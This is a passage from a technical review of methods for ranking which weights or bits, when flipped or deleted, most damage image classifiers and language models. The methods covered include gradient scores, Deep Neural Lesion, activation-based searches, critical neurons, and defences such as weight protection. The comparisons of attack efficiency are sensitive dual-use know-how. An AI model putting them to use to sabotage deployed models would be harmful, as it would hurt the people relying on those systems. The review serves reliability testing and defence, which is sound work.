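|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of every parameter | 237 billion | About 59,000 years | The true ranking of all single flips |
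| One flip per parameter | 14.8 billion | About 3,700 years | The true ranking of the flips tested |
| Random sample | 9,604 | About 21 hours | The share of harmful flips, to within one percentage point |
| SBFA, one round | 100 | 18 minutes | The most damaging of 100 selected flips |

One round of SBFA is about 100 million times faster than testing one flip per parameter. Even with a thousand A100s, testing one flip per parameter would take 3.7 years, longer than the 942 days that Hong and colleagues estimated for VGG16 in 2019. SBFA is faster because it leaves more than 99.9999% of the parameters untested, so the value of its result depends on how well the score selects the 100 it does test.

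## Does the gradient find what exhaustive testing or simpler rules would find?

A direct check needs a network small enough to test completely. Levy and colleagues used a digit classifier with about 50,000 weights and compared two ways of choosing which top exponent bits to flip. The exhaustive method tested the flip in each weight separately on 128 images, then made the most harmful flips together. The gradient method made the flips that ranked highest by gradient × weight, also calculated on 128 images. The gradient method needs computation equivalent to three forward passes, compared with about 50,000 for the exhaustive method.

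They repeated each experiment 15 times with different images and measured the relative accuracy drop on the whole validation set:

| Bits flipped | Exhaustive choice | Gradient choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 35 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 140 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

A single flip chosen by the gradient did almost as much damage as one chosen by exhaustive testing. Either flip nearly reduced the network to guessing, which for ten digits means an accuracy drop of about 0.9. At 35 flips, the gap is between a network that guesses and one that gets about 97% of the digits wrong. The damage from exhaustive testing falls after 35 flips because the method chooses flips by their individual effects, which can partly cancel when combined.

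This was an easy test for the gradient. Hong and colleagues found that about half of the weights in similar digit classifiers were vulnerable to exponent-bit flips. If thousands of flips are ruinous, even a rough ranking will put one of them first. Levy and colleagues also report only how much damage each method caused, not which weights it chose, so the gradient may have found different weights that were about as harmful.

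The random results are harder to explain. If half the weights were vulnerable, 15 random flips would almost always ruin the network, but the average drop was only 0.37. Either this network had far fewer vulnerable weights than the ones Hong and colleagues tested, or the random flips differed in some way.

A harder test allows only flips that keep each weight within the network's original range. Under that rule, one flip chosen with the gradient did no measurable damage, and 35 flips produced a drop of 0.61. Levy and colleagues did not run an exhaustive search under the same rule, so it is unclear whether the gradient search missed a harmful flip or none existed. They also skipped the exhaustive search on a much larger VGG network because it would have taken too much computation.

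### Rankings of filters and layers

Pruning research offers a fuller comparison because pruning requires ranking everything in the network, not just finding one bad example. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) deleted the filters of three ImageNet classifiers one at a time and measured how much the loss changed on a few thousand images. They then compared the resulting ranking with scores that take less computation. For their gradient score, they attached a switch to each filter's output, as SNIP does for single weights, and squared the gradient of the loss with respect to that switch.

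They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Network | Gradient score, whole network | Weight size, whole network | Gradient score, within layers | Weight size, within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 | 0.870 | 0.651 |
| VGG11 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.974 | 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 | 0.849 | 0.737 |

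The gradient ranking was closer to the exhaustive ranking in every case. Its advantage in DenseNet-201 was much larger across the whole network than within layers, which suggests that weight size is a particularly poor guide for comparing parameters in different layers.

The result also depended on the switch's position. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.924 with the switch after batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs, and 0.295 with the switch before it. This is probably because batch normalisation undoes a small change in the size of a filter's output but cannot restore a deleted filter, so the slope measured before it is a poor predictor of the effect of deletion.

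These correlations are for whole filters, which contain many weights each, so they may not carry over to single weights. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the worst change is near the top of the list. Spearman's formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a score ranks a million parameters perfectly, except that it swaps the most damaging one with number 10,000. The correlation is still above 0.99999999, but a search that tests the top 100 candidates misses the worst parameter.

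Pruning studies that report accuracy only after retraining are weaker evidence that a score predicts immediate damage, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the scores of deleted weights with the network's accuracy after retraining and found almost no relationship, with rank correlations of −0.006 for weight size and 0.046 for a gradient score. The remaining weights cannot compensate after a memory error, so this result does not count against using the gradient to predict immediate damage.

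Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAFER*, compared quick-to-compute scores with an exhaustive ranking of layers. They trained thousands of tiny networks to separate two groups of points, disturbed each layer in turn, and recorded how much the outputs changed. They counted a score as correct only if it ranked all of a network's layers in exactly the right order. On average, the gradient and gradient × weight each did this for 43% of networks, and weight size did it for 35%.

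The averages conceal large differences between network designs. When the disturbance was a large shift in some of a layer's weights, which resembles bit flips, the gradient ranked the layers in exactly the right order in 60% of plain networks, compared with 32% for weight size. In networks with shortcut connections, both methods succeeded 30% of the time. In transformers, the design behind most language models, neither ever succeeded, and the best of the ten scores tested reached 14%. An exact order is a strict requirement, so a score that fails it may still find some vulnerable weights. But the gradient's good results on image classifiers are not enough to show that it ranks layers well in language models.

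Yvinec and colleagues also simulated random bit errors in ResNet-50, using each score to decide which layers to check for errors. The plain gradient gave the worst protection, while gradient × weight was among the best. This supports a score that includes the size of a change, although the errors affected activations as well as weights. With a good ranking, checking 17 of the 52 layers kept the loss of accuracy below 1%.

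### Weight size and position: Deep Neural Lesion

Galil and colleagues asked how much damage they could do without a gradient. Their method, Deep Neural Lesion, flips the sign bits of the weights largest in magnitude in the first ten layers. In image networks it flips at most one weight per filter. It needs no data and never runs the network.

The Taylor expansion explains why size can work. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by −2w. If training has brought the gradient close to zero, only the curvature term matters, and the predicted rise in loss is

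½ × h × (2w)² = 2 × h × w²

Within a layer where every weight has about the same curvature h, flipping the sign of the largest weight therefore does the most damage. This fails when the curvature varies. In the two-weight network, w₂ is six times as large as w₁, but the curvature for w₁ is 36 times as high, so flipping either sign does the same damage.

Restricting the search to early layers helps because curvature can vary so much between layers. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, the largest weights are in the later layers. Flipping the signs of the five largest weights in the whole network reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. When Galil and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, one sign flip reduced accuracy by 93.9%.

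The version with one gradient calculation uses the gradient g of the sum of the outputs on a random input, such as an image of pure noise. Each weight's score is

|w| + |g × w + ½ × w² × g²|

This score uses the sum of the outputs instead of a loss, so it estimates how strongly a weight affects the outputs, not whether a flip makes them worse.

The paper's best-known result, a 99.8% loss of accuracy in ResNet-50 after two sign flips, comes from the gradient version. Size and position alone achieved only 6.6% with two flips. But ResNet-50 is an extreme case. Galil and colleagues tested both versions on 48 ImageNet classifiers, and averaging their figures for individual models gives a much smaller difference:

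| Result across 48 models | Size and position | With one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy lost, over 1 to 10 flips | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Models in which this version did more damage | 12 | 21 |
| Models that lost over 60% of accuracy after 10 flips | 42 | 42 |

The two versions tied in the remaining 15 models, including all four VGG networks, probably because the gradient part of the score was too small to change the choice of weights. In other models, adding the gradient could make a large difference. It raised the average loss from 31.8% to 99.8% in ResNet-50 but reduced it from 49.5% to 7.5% in EfficientNetV2-S. Random flips did far less damage than either version, and in many models even 100,000 of them had little effect.

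Three language models gave similarly mixed results on a set of 50 mathematics problems. Choosing parameters by size and position alone reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy to zero with two flips, while the gradient version needed four. The gradient version did better on Qwen3-4B, where four flips removed 95% of the accuracy, while choosing by size took 14 flips to remove all of it. On Nemotron Nano, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient version needed 17 flips and choosing by size needed 32.

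The gradient version's success also depended on which layers it searched. The results for Qwen3-30B and Nemotron Nano come from searches of the first five blocks of layers. When Galil and colleagues let the gradient version choose from all layers, it failed to remove 90% of either model's accuracy within 100 flips. Choosing parameters by size alone still did so, with seven flips for Qwen3-30B and 87 for Nemotron Nano. On Qwen3-4B, however, both versions did better when they could use every layer. A tester cannot know in advance which range of layers will work best, so it is worth trying more than one.

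Galil and colleagues also report that Deep Neural Lesion often needs fewer flips than Progressive Bit Search. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, five flips chosen by size and position removed 99.3% of the accuracy, while ten from Progressive Bit Search removed 90.9%. In ResNet-50, however, Progressive Bit Search needed five flips, while selection by size needed eight. These comparisons are rough. The paper gives identical figures for 8-bit and full-precision networks, although the usual 8-bit format has no single bit that reverses a weight's sign. For eight size-based flips in ResNet-50, the comparison gives a loss of 99.7%, but the paper's detailed results show only 40.8%.

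### Protecting the largest early weights

A cheap rule is useful to a defender if the weights it picks are also the ones that a more thorough search would use. To test this, Galil and colleagues protected the weights that Deep Neural Lesion ranked highest and then ran Progressive Bit Search with up to ten flips. The figures show the average accuracy lost:

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
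|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

This is a strong result for the first three networks. Protecting about 250 weights in ResNet-50 cut the damage by more than half, and protecting 1% of the weights removed almost all of it. The paper claims that 1% was enough for every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy. The search was also limited to ten flips, so a longer one might get around the protection.

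Another test used 16 networks that lost at least half of their accuracy after 100,000 random sign flips. Protecting the largest 1% of weights greatly reduced the damage, while protecting a random 20% barely helped. Weight size is therefore a good way to choose which weights to protect against random sign errors in image networks. The test is weaker evidence about defending against a deliberate search, which can target the unprotected weights.

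### Unusually large activations

In language models, the size of the activations often matters as much as the size of the weights. A layer multiplies each input activation x by a weight, so an error Δ in the weight changes the layer's output by x × Δ. If the activation is 30 times as large, the same error changes the output 30 times as much.

Liu and Chen found a clear example in *Rotated Robustness*. OPT-125M collapsed in 26 of their 500 random-error trials, and its perplexity rose to 6,442 in the worst one. The single flips that they traced as causes of collapse were all in weights that receive input channel 706 (a channel is one position in a layer's list of activations). Channel 706's activations reached about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

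Their defence provides further evidence. It rotates the activations, which spreads each large value over many channels, and applies the reverse rotation to the weights so that the layer's output stays the same. Spreading a value evenly over d channels divides it by √d. OPT-125M has 768 channels, so a value of 6 would shrink to about 0.22, close to the normal range. With this defence, none of the 1,000 random-error trials on each tested model caused a collapse. This is not a perfect test of the cause, because the rotation changes the stored weights as well as the activations.

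Finding large activations takes only forward passes. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in activation. Nine weights appeared for every text, and the complete list stopped changing after about 100 texts. Apple's researchers first found super weights through such spikes, and deleting between one and six of these weights ruined text prediction in all five models that Subramanian and colleagues tested.

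By contrast, the weights they chose by size alone in five other models were harmless to delete, even though those in Qwen2.5-1.5B were bigger than the largest in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83). This suggests that activations are a better guide to vulnerable weights than size is, but the two groups contain different models, and the five may have no weight whose deletion would do serious damage.

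Almalky and colleagues turned the idea into a complete search. They first choose the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, which in Llama-2-7B is the second. They then score each weight in that layer as

size of weight × size of its input activations

where the second factor combines the activations from all the example texts. Finally, they test top-bit flips in the high-scoring weights and keep the worst one. They call the search "gray-box" because it can run on a public model of the same design instead of the exact model under test.

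The search using the activation score needed between one and 16 bit flips to ruin text generation in 8-bit models. In 4-bit models, one flip was enough for Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity from 14 to 665, but Mistral-7B needed 24. The search chose nearly the same weights with each of the four text collections used to produce the activations. Almalky and colleagues do not compare their flip counts with those of gradient searches on the same models, so their results show that the activation score works but not whether it works as well as the gradient.

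A large activation is not always important. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes removing the channel with the largest activations from each of two models. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words, then repeated itself whatever the prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy on mathematics problems. In LLaDA, the removed channel's activations were up to five times as large as the next largest channel's, whereas several channels in Llama had activations of similar size. A rule based on activation size is probably most reliable when one channel's activations are much larger than the rest.

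### What the gradient adds

For a weight in an ordinary layer, the gradient equals the input activation times the slope of the loss at the output that the weight feeds into. An activation score leaves out that slope, so it measures how much a change to the weight disturbs the layer's output, not how much that disturbance affects the loss.

In the two-weight network, this omission gives the wrong ranking:

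| Weight | Size | Input activation | Size × activation | Gradient × weight | Rise in loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| w₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The activation score rates w₂ as three times as important as w₁ because it doesn't account for w₂ later tripling any error from w₁. The gradient includes this effect.

In bit-flip experiments on image classifiers, scores that follow a weight's effect through to the output also identified vulnerable weights better than weight size did. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the weights. In AlexNet and VGG16, flips in the weights with the most credit did more damage than flips in the largest weights, which did more than random flips.

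The gradient also shows which direction of change in a parameter would do harm. Parameter size and activation don't show this, so a search based on them will use some of its forward passes to test flips that the gradient would have ruled out.

Gradients from different examples can cancel when averaged, which can hide a vulnerable weight. An activation score avoids this problem because it combines sizes, which are never negative and so can't cancel. This may be one reason rules without gradients compete so well on trained networks.

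The scores can also rank parameters very differently. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) compared weight size × activation with gradient size for 2 million LoRA parameters in Qwen2.5-3B. LoRA matrices are small additions that engineers train to adapt a model to a new task. The rank correlation was only 0.086, so a parameter's place in one ranking barely predicted its place in the other. This does not show which ranking is closer to the true damage, and the correlation might be higher for the model's original weights or for gradient × weight.

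A simpler rule is enough to show that a network can fail. For exponent flips, even choosing bits at random may work. Galil and colleagues found that one random flip in the early layers of Qwen3-30B reduced its accuracy to 6%. Ranking weights by size and position also gives a sensible first list to protect in an image network, and an activation score suits a language model whose gradients do not fit in memory. A simpler rule will not save much time, because testing the candidates usually takes much longer than calculating the gradient.

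The gradient and these rules are not safe replacements for each other when searching for the worst change. Across the 48 image classifiers, Deep Neural Lesion removed an average of 61.7% of accuracy without the gradient and 63.2% with it, but choosing the more damaging version for each model raises the average to 69.1%. A tester who can run 100 forward tests should therefore consider dividing them between the top candidates from several scores.

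## When does the gradient misjudge a single parameter?

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a very small change in a parameter, so it is misleading when the loss behaves differently over the full change. The choice of examples in the batch and numerical errors can also make it misleading. Some of these failures only distort the predicted damage, which matters little if the candidates stay in roughly the right order. Others give a vulnerable parameter a score of zero, so the search never tests it.

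### Changes too large for a straight line

The smooth-bit score that Levy and colleagues use for exponent flips shows how large the error can be. If p is the bit's position, counting from 0 for the lowest exponent bit, changing the bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight w by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. The slope of that exponential curve at the current weight is

slope = ln 2 × 2ᵖ × w

For the top bit, p is 7 and 2ᵖ is 128, so a weight of 0.5 has a slope of about 44. The real flip changes the weight by 1.7 × 10³⁸. The gap shrinks quickly at lower positions, as these figures show (all are multiples of the weight):

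| Exponent bit | Smooth estimate | Real change, 0 to 1 | Real change, 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0.69 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | +15 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 11 | +65,535 | almost −1 |
| 7 (top) | 89 | +3.4 × 10³⁸ | almost −1 |

The ranking can still be useful for top-bit flips from 0 to 1, since both figures scale with the weight. A large gradient also means the weight affects the loss on these examples, so an enormous value there will probably reach the output. But the ranking doesn't separate ruinous flips from mild ones in which the enormous value is negative and the next ReLU replaces it with zero. It also ranks weights of 2 or more too high, because their top bit is already 1. The slope for a weight of 2 is 177, four times that for 0.5, but the flip only reduces the weight to zero.

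Comparing different bit positions is riskier. A weight of 0.01 has the stored exponent `01111000`. Flipping bit 2 raises the weight to 0.16, while flipping bit 6 shrinks it almost to zero. The first change is about 15 times as large as the second, but the smooth estimate is 16 times as large for bit 6 as for bit 2.

Experiments also show that flipping a higher exponent bit does not always do more harm. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports that damage to a satellite anomaly detector peaked at bit 25 of the 32-bit format, which is exponent bit 2. Wang, Gong and colleagues ran more than 150,000 trials on image classifiers and found that some middle exponent bits did more harm than higher ones. The harm also depends on the original value. When Bires and colleagues flipped the same bit in 65,536 activations of one ResNet8 layer, accuracy fell sharply for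 some ranges of values and barely changed for others.

Using the actual change in the parameter takes one subtraction per flip and corrects the size of the change, but still assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. Adding curvature can help with moderate changes and takes about as much computation as another gradient. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), sign and mantissa flips in bfloat16 are moderate, since a sign flip changes a value by twice its size and even flipping every mantissa bit changes it by less than its size. Curvature doesn't help with the largest exponent flips, because the score squares the change, and the square of 10³⁸ is too large to store in the 32-bit format.

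### Zero gradients

Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 through a weight of −0.2. The result is negative, so the unit outputs 0. The network multiplies this by 5 and adds 3 from its other units, giving an output of 3. If the correct answer is 2, the squared-error loss is 1. Changing the weight slightly, to −0.199, leaves the unit off, so the gradient is zero. But flipping the weight's sign turns the unit on, which raises the output to 4 and the loss to 4.

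Curvature does not help here, because it is also zero while the unit is off. The weight is completely hidden only if the unit is off for every example in the batch.

The two-weight network would be at a trained minimum if w₁ were 1/3 instead of 0.5. Its output would be 2, and the loss and both gradients would be zero, but deleting w₁ would still raise the loss to 4. The curvature for w₁ is 72, so its curvature score is ½ × 72 × (1/3)² = 4, which equals the actual increase in loss.

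A very confident output can make both the gradient and the curvature almost useless. Suppose a two-class network has one weight of 10 and an input of 1, and converts the result into a probability of 0.99995 for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is almost flat there:

| | Delete the weight | Flip its sign |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.00045 | 0.00091 |
| Estimate with curvature | 0.0027 | 0.010 |
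| Actual rise in loss | 0.69 | 10 |

Even with curvature, the estimate for the sign flip is about a thousand times too small.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that protects the weights a network needs for earlier tasks. When the network gives nearly all the probability to the correct class, the final-layer gradients are close to zero for every class. The method's importance scores, called Fisher scores, square these gradients, so they are even smaller.

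Choosing examples the network is less certain about reduces this problem and takes little extra computation. A tester can also calculate gradients of the raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. This may not be enough, because *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that raw scores can flatten too.

### Averaging the gradient along the change

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* examines this flattening by multiplying every pixel in an image by a number between 0 and 1. For most images, the network's score levelled off by the time the multiplier reached 0.2. The gradient for the original image could therefore be tiny even though the network depended on the image's features. Gradients for the dimmed versions can reveal this dependence.

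Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's outputs, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the real input. *EAP-GP* (2025) describes the usual approximation, which calculates the gradient at k points along the path. The method was designed for inputs, but the same calculation works for a change Δ to one weight:

change in loss ≈ Δ × average gradient at k points between the old and new values

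For the sign flip in the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 at −0.1 and 15 at 0.1. Multiplying the average, 7.5, by the change of 0.4 gives the correct rise of 3. The confident network needs more points. For deleting its weight, the estimated rise is 0.067 using one point halfway along the path and 0.65 using five evenly spaced points, close to the actual 0.69.

Averaging five gradients isn't practical for scoring weights separately. It takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes, whereas changing the weight and measuring the loss takes one forward pass and gives an exact answer. Averaging saves computation only if all the weights are changed together, so that each backward pass scores every weight.

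In the original two-weight network, the gradient calculated with both weights halved predicts that deleting either one will raise the loss by 3.75. The actual increase is 3, while the ordinary first-order estimate is −6. A shared path may work less well in a deep network, because halving every weight can shrink the signal at every layer until almost nothing reaches the output.

### An unrepresentative batch

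A small batch can leave out the examples that make a parameter matter. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random batch of 256 images has about a 77% chance of containing none from a particular class. If a unit turns on only for that class, the weights feeding it will have zero gradients on such a batch, even though a flip in one of them could turn the unit on for every image. The tester would need about 3,000 random images for a 95% chance of including the class.

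In *Bit-Flip Attack*, batches of 16 images did only slightly worse than batches of 128. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a very small batch may not represent the whole test set.

The choice of batch seems to matter more when harmful flips are rare. Levy and colleagues used 15 random batches on the small digit classifier. Across those batches, the relative accuracy drop had a standard deviation of 0.03 for one unrestricted exponent flip and 0.12 for 35 flips that kept weights within their original range.

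Computing the gradient on several batches takes proportionally more computation, but adds little to the total time if most of that time is spent testing candidates. Based on the timings Guo and colleagues report for SBFA, using five times as many examples for the gradient would lengthen the search by about 13% to 25%. The top candidates from each batch are worth keeping along with those from the average, because positive and negative gradients can cancel when averaged.

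### Overflow and vanished gradients

The largest number the 32-bit format can store is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 1.7 × 10³⁸, so multiplying the result by an activation of 3 overflows to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, gives NaN ("not a number"). Weights from 1 up to 2 become infinity or NaN immediately, because the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the format reserves for these values. *V-ABFT* (2026) warns that infinities and NaNs can spread through the entire model.

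Invalid values can make a search discard its most harmful candidate. NaN never tests as greater than a number, so a program that keeps a flip only if it produces the highest loss so far will reject one that produces NaN. A tester can avoid this with almost no extra work by counting invalid outputs as failures. The range limits that Guo and colleagues use can also prevent crashes, but they exclude many of the most harmful exponent flips.

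An extreme flip can also stop an iterative search without causing an overflow. Levy and colleagues write that the gradients of the other weights become zero after a top-exponent flip, so they choose all such flips from the original network's gradients. They do not explain why, but ReLU is a likely cause. Suppose a unit outputs 10³⁷ and feeds two units through weights of −0.3 and −0.1. Both receive huge negative inputs, so their ReLUs output zero and pass no gradient back. If this happens to a whole layer, the weights in earlier layers have zero gradients unless a shortcut connection bypasses that layer.

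Range limits make it possible to keep recalculating the gradient. Levy and colleagues made 70 in-range flips in a larger, VGG-based digit classifier. Choosing all 70 from one set of gradients caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.08. Choosing seven at a time, with new gradients for each of ten rounds, caused a drop of 0.84. The ten-round method needs ten times as many gradient calculations and layer tests.

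### Gradient masking in quantised networks

Quantisation can also make the gradient zero. With a step of 0.01, both 0.537 and 0.538 round to 0.54, so a very small change to the original value has no effect on the rounded one. During training, engineers often use a straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1 in the backward pass and so gives a usable gradient, though not the true one. Uninformative gradients can make a network look harder to damage than it is, which is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

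Rakin and colleagues argue that their search avoids this problem. They calculate gradients with respect to weights that are already rounded, so the calculation does not pass through the rounding. They also point out that the search remains effective with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights.

The first argument is convincing for a network that rounds only its weights. But many quantised networks also round their activations, which reintroduces a rounding step between the weight and the loss. The second argument is weaker because the results show that the gradient finds some harmful bits, but not that it finds the worst ones. Neither argument rules out zero gradients from inactive ReLU units or very confident outputs.

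A tester can check for masking by running an equal number of forward tests on candidates chosen without gradients, for example by activation size. This doubles the testing time. If changing those candidates damages the network more than changing the ones chosen by gradient, the gradient is a poor way to choose parameters in that network.

### Combining curvature with test results

Weng and colleagues compared gradient and curvature rankings with exhaustive tests of their four small quantised networks. Their curvature score uses the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are directions in which all the weights can move together. Each has an eigenvalue that gives the curvature in that direction. With θ for the weights, v for an eigenvector and λ for its eigenvalue, the scores are

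the sum of λ × (v · θ) × v over the k largest eigenvalues

The dot product v · θ measures how far the weights point in that direction, and multiplying by the final v distributes the result among the weights. The calculation does not build the full Hessian, so its time and memory grow only linearly with the number of parameters.

For flips of the top bit, the rank correlations with the exhaustive results were:

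| Network | Curvature | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector network | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Medium detector network | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Large detector network | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Curvature did slightly better in every network. Elsewhere, the paper gives the curvature figure for the medium detector network as 0.508 and doesn't explain the difference. When Weng and colleagues ranked all the bits together, the advantage almost disappeared. Both methods ranked every top bit above every second bit, and so on, even when a lower bit did more damage.

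Despite a good correlation, the curvature ranking did not produce a short list of the worst bits. In the medium detector network, finding the most sensitive 1% of bits required testing about 18% of all bits in ranked order. Top bits make up 16.7% of that network, so the tests covered every top bit and some second bits.

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, address the fixed bit order by combining the curvature ranking with adaptive fault injection, in which earlier results guide later tests:

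1. Rank the parameters by curvature.
2. List all the top bits in that order, then all the second bits, and continue down to the lowest bits.
3. Begin testing, and use the measured damage to choose which bit to test next.

They attribute many exceptions to the fixed order to operations such as ReLU, which can hide the effect of a high bit. The adaptive method found half of the sensitive bits faster than curvature alone in two of three networks. The figures show how much faster each method was than testing bits in random order:

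| Network | Curvature alone | PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|
| ECON-T-L, particle detector | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel-L | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10-L | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

Speedups this large are possible only if sensitive bits are a small minority. In the 2024 experiments, 83% of the bits in the CIFAR-10 classifier were sensitive, so the newer study probably uses a stricter definition or a different network.

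Adapting the order requires no extra forward passes, because it uses the results of tests that the search would run anyway. It may help less in a language model, where a search might test only 100 parameters out of billions and so produce few results to use.

Testing more candidates is the most general remedy, since a forward pass measures the damage regardless of the gradient's estimate. At SBFA's speed on Qwen3-14B, testing 100 candidates would take about 13 minutes, and testing 1,000 would take about 2 hours and 12 minutes. *SliceFI* (Meza, 2025) reduces the computation for each test by storing and reusing layer outputs. This saves little when the candidates are in the first layers, where many of the ruinous flips in Llama-3.1-8B were.

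Testing more of the top-scoring candidates is still unlikely to reach a parameter with a score of zero. The tester can reserve some tests for random flips or use importance sampling, as Colucci and colleagues did, with a minimum chance of selection for every parameter. In a large model, either method would still be very unlikely to select any particular parameter that the gradient missed.

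## Why can gradient search miss the worst combination of changes?

The worst single changes may not form the worst combination, because changes can cancel or reinforce each other. Even the flips that Levy and colleagues chose by exhaustive testing partly cancelled each other when combined.

### Changes that cancel

A filter multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With two weights, its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Flipping the sign of w₁ replaces w₁x₁ with −w₁x₁, so the output changes by −2w₁x₁. Flipping both signs changes it by

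−2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ have similar sizes but opposite signs, this total is close to zero, however much damage each flip does alone.

Galil and colleagues point out that edge-detecting filters often meet this condition. These filters have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. For example, take weights of 2 and −2 and pixel values of 0.8 and 0.7. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output by −3.2, and flipping the second changes it by +2.8, but flipping both changes it by only −0.4.

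The same happens on average over many image patches. The mean squared change from flipping both signs is

4 × (w₁² × mean of x₁² + w₂² × mean of x₂² + 2 × w₁ × w₂ × mean of x₁x₂)

If x₁² and x₂² both average 1 and x₁x₂ averages 0.9, one flip in this filter produces a mean squared change of 16, but two flips produce only 3.2.

This explains Deep Neural Lesion's rule of one flip per filter, but the rule is only a rough guide. Two flips in one filter reinforce each other when w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ have the same sign, and flips in different filters can cancel where a later layer adds their outputs.

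### Changes that do harm only together

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found the opposite effect in language models. They masked neurons, the units that make up a layer, by setting their outputs to zero. This has about the same effect as deleting every weight that feeds the neuron. In each of two small Llama models they identified four critical neurons, then measured perplexity after masking every possible subset of the four:

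| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Worst single neuron | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Worst pair | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Worst three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, masking any one of these four neurons alone raised perplexity by at most 3%. If their separate effects on the loss had added up, masking all four would have raised perplexity to about 19.6. Testing one neuron at a time would not have revealed any sign of the collapse. Testing every set of four is impossible because the researchers count about 62 million neurons in the model, which makes about 6 × 10²⁹ sets.

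Qin and colleagues looked for critical neurons by adding random noise to the input 100 times and ranking the neurons by how much their activations moved on average. They then masked neurons in ranked order, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This procedure keeps adding neurons even when masking the previous ones did almost nothing, so it can find a set that causes severe damage only when masked together. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they had to mask between 3 and 45 neurons to reach that threshold.

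Ranking neurons by gradient size worked much worse. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly.

Qin and colleagues tested only sets of top-ranked neurons, so a smaller ruinous set than the ones they call minimal could exist further down the ranking. Ruining a language model also doesn't always take a combination of changes, since deleting a single "super weight" is enough to ruin Llama-7B.

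### How greedy search goes wrong

Two tiny networks show how both effects can mislead a greedy search. The first computes a weighted sum of three inputs, all equal to 1, with weights −2.5 (A), 2 (B) and 1.5 (C). Its output of 1 is correct, so the loss is zero. The permitted change is to flip the sign of a weight.

In the second network, weights B and C are redundant with each other. Each feeds a unit that outputs 3, and the network keeps only the larger of the two outputs, as many image classifiers do. It then adds 1 from weight A to get the correct output of 4. The permitted change here is deleting a weight.

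| Weights changed | Loss when flips cancel | Loss when weights back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 25 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 49 | 9 |

A greedy search for two changes picks A first in both networks. In the first network, flipping any second weight after A lowers the loss, so the highest loss the search can reach is 25, from flipping A alone. It misses the pair that gives a loss of 49. Flipping A and B, the two weights that do the most damage individually, gives a loss of only 1. In the second network, deleting B or C after A doesn't change the loss, so the search ends at a loss of 1 instead of 9.

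Recalculating the gradient after each change does not solve the problem, because the new gradient is calculated with A already changed, and a greedy search never undoes a change.

The same thing could happen in Llama-3.2-1B. Masking the ten top-ranked neurons in other components raised its perplexity to 73.6, while masking the worst three of the four critical neurons raised it only to 24.9. A search that always takes the largest immediate increase might keep choosing neurons like those ten and never reach the ruinous combination of all four critical neurons.

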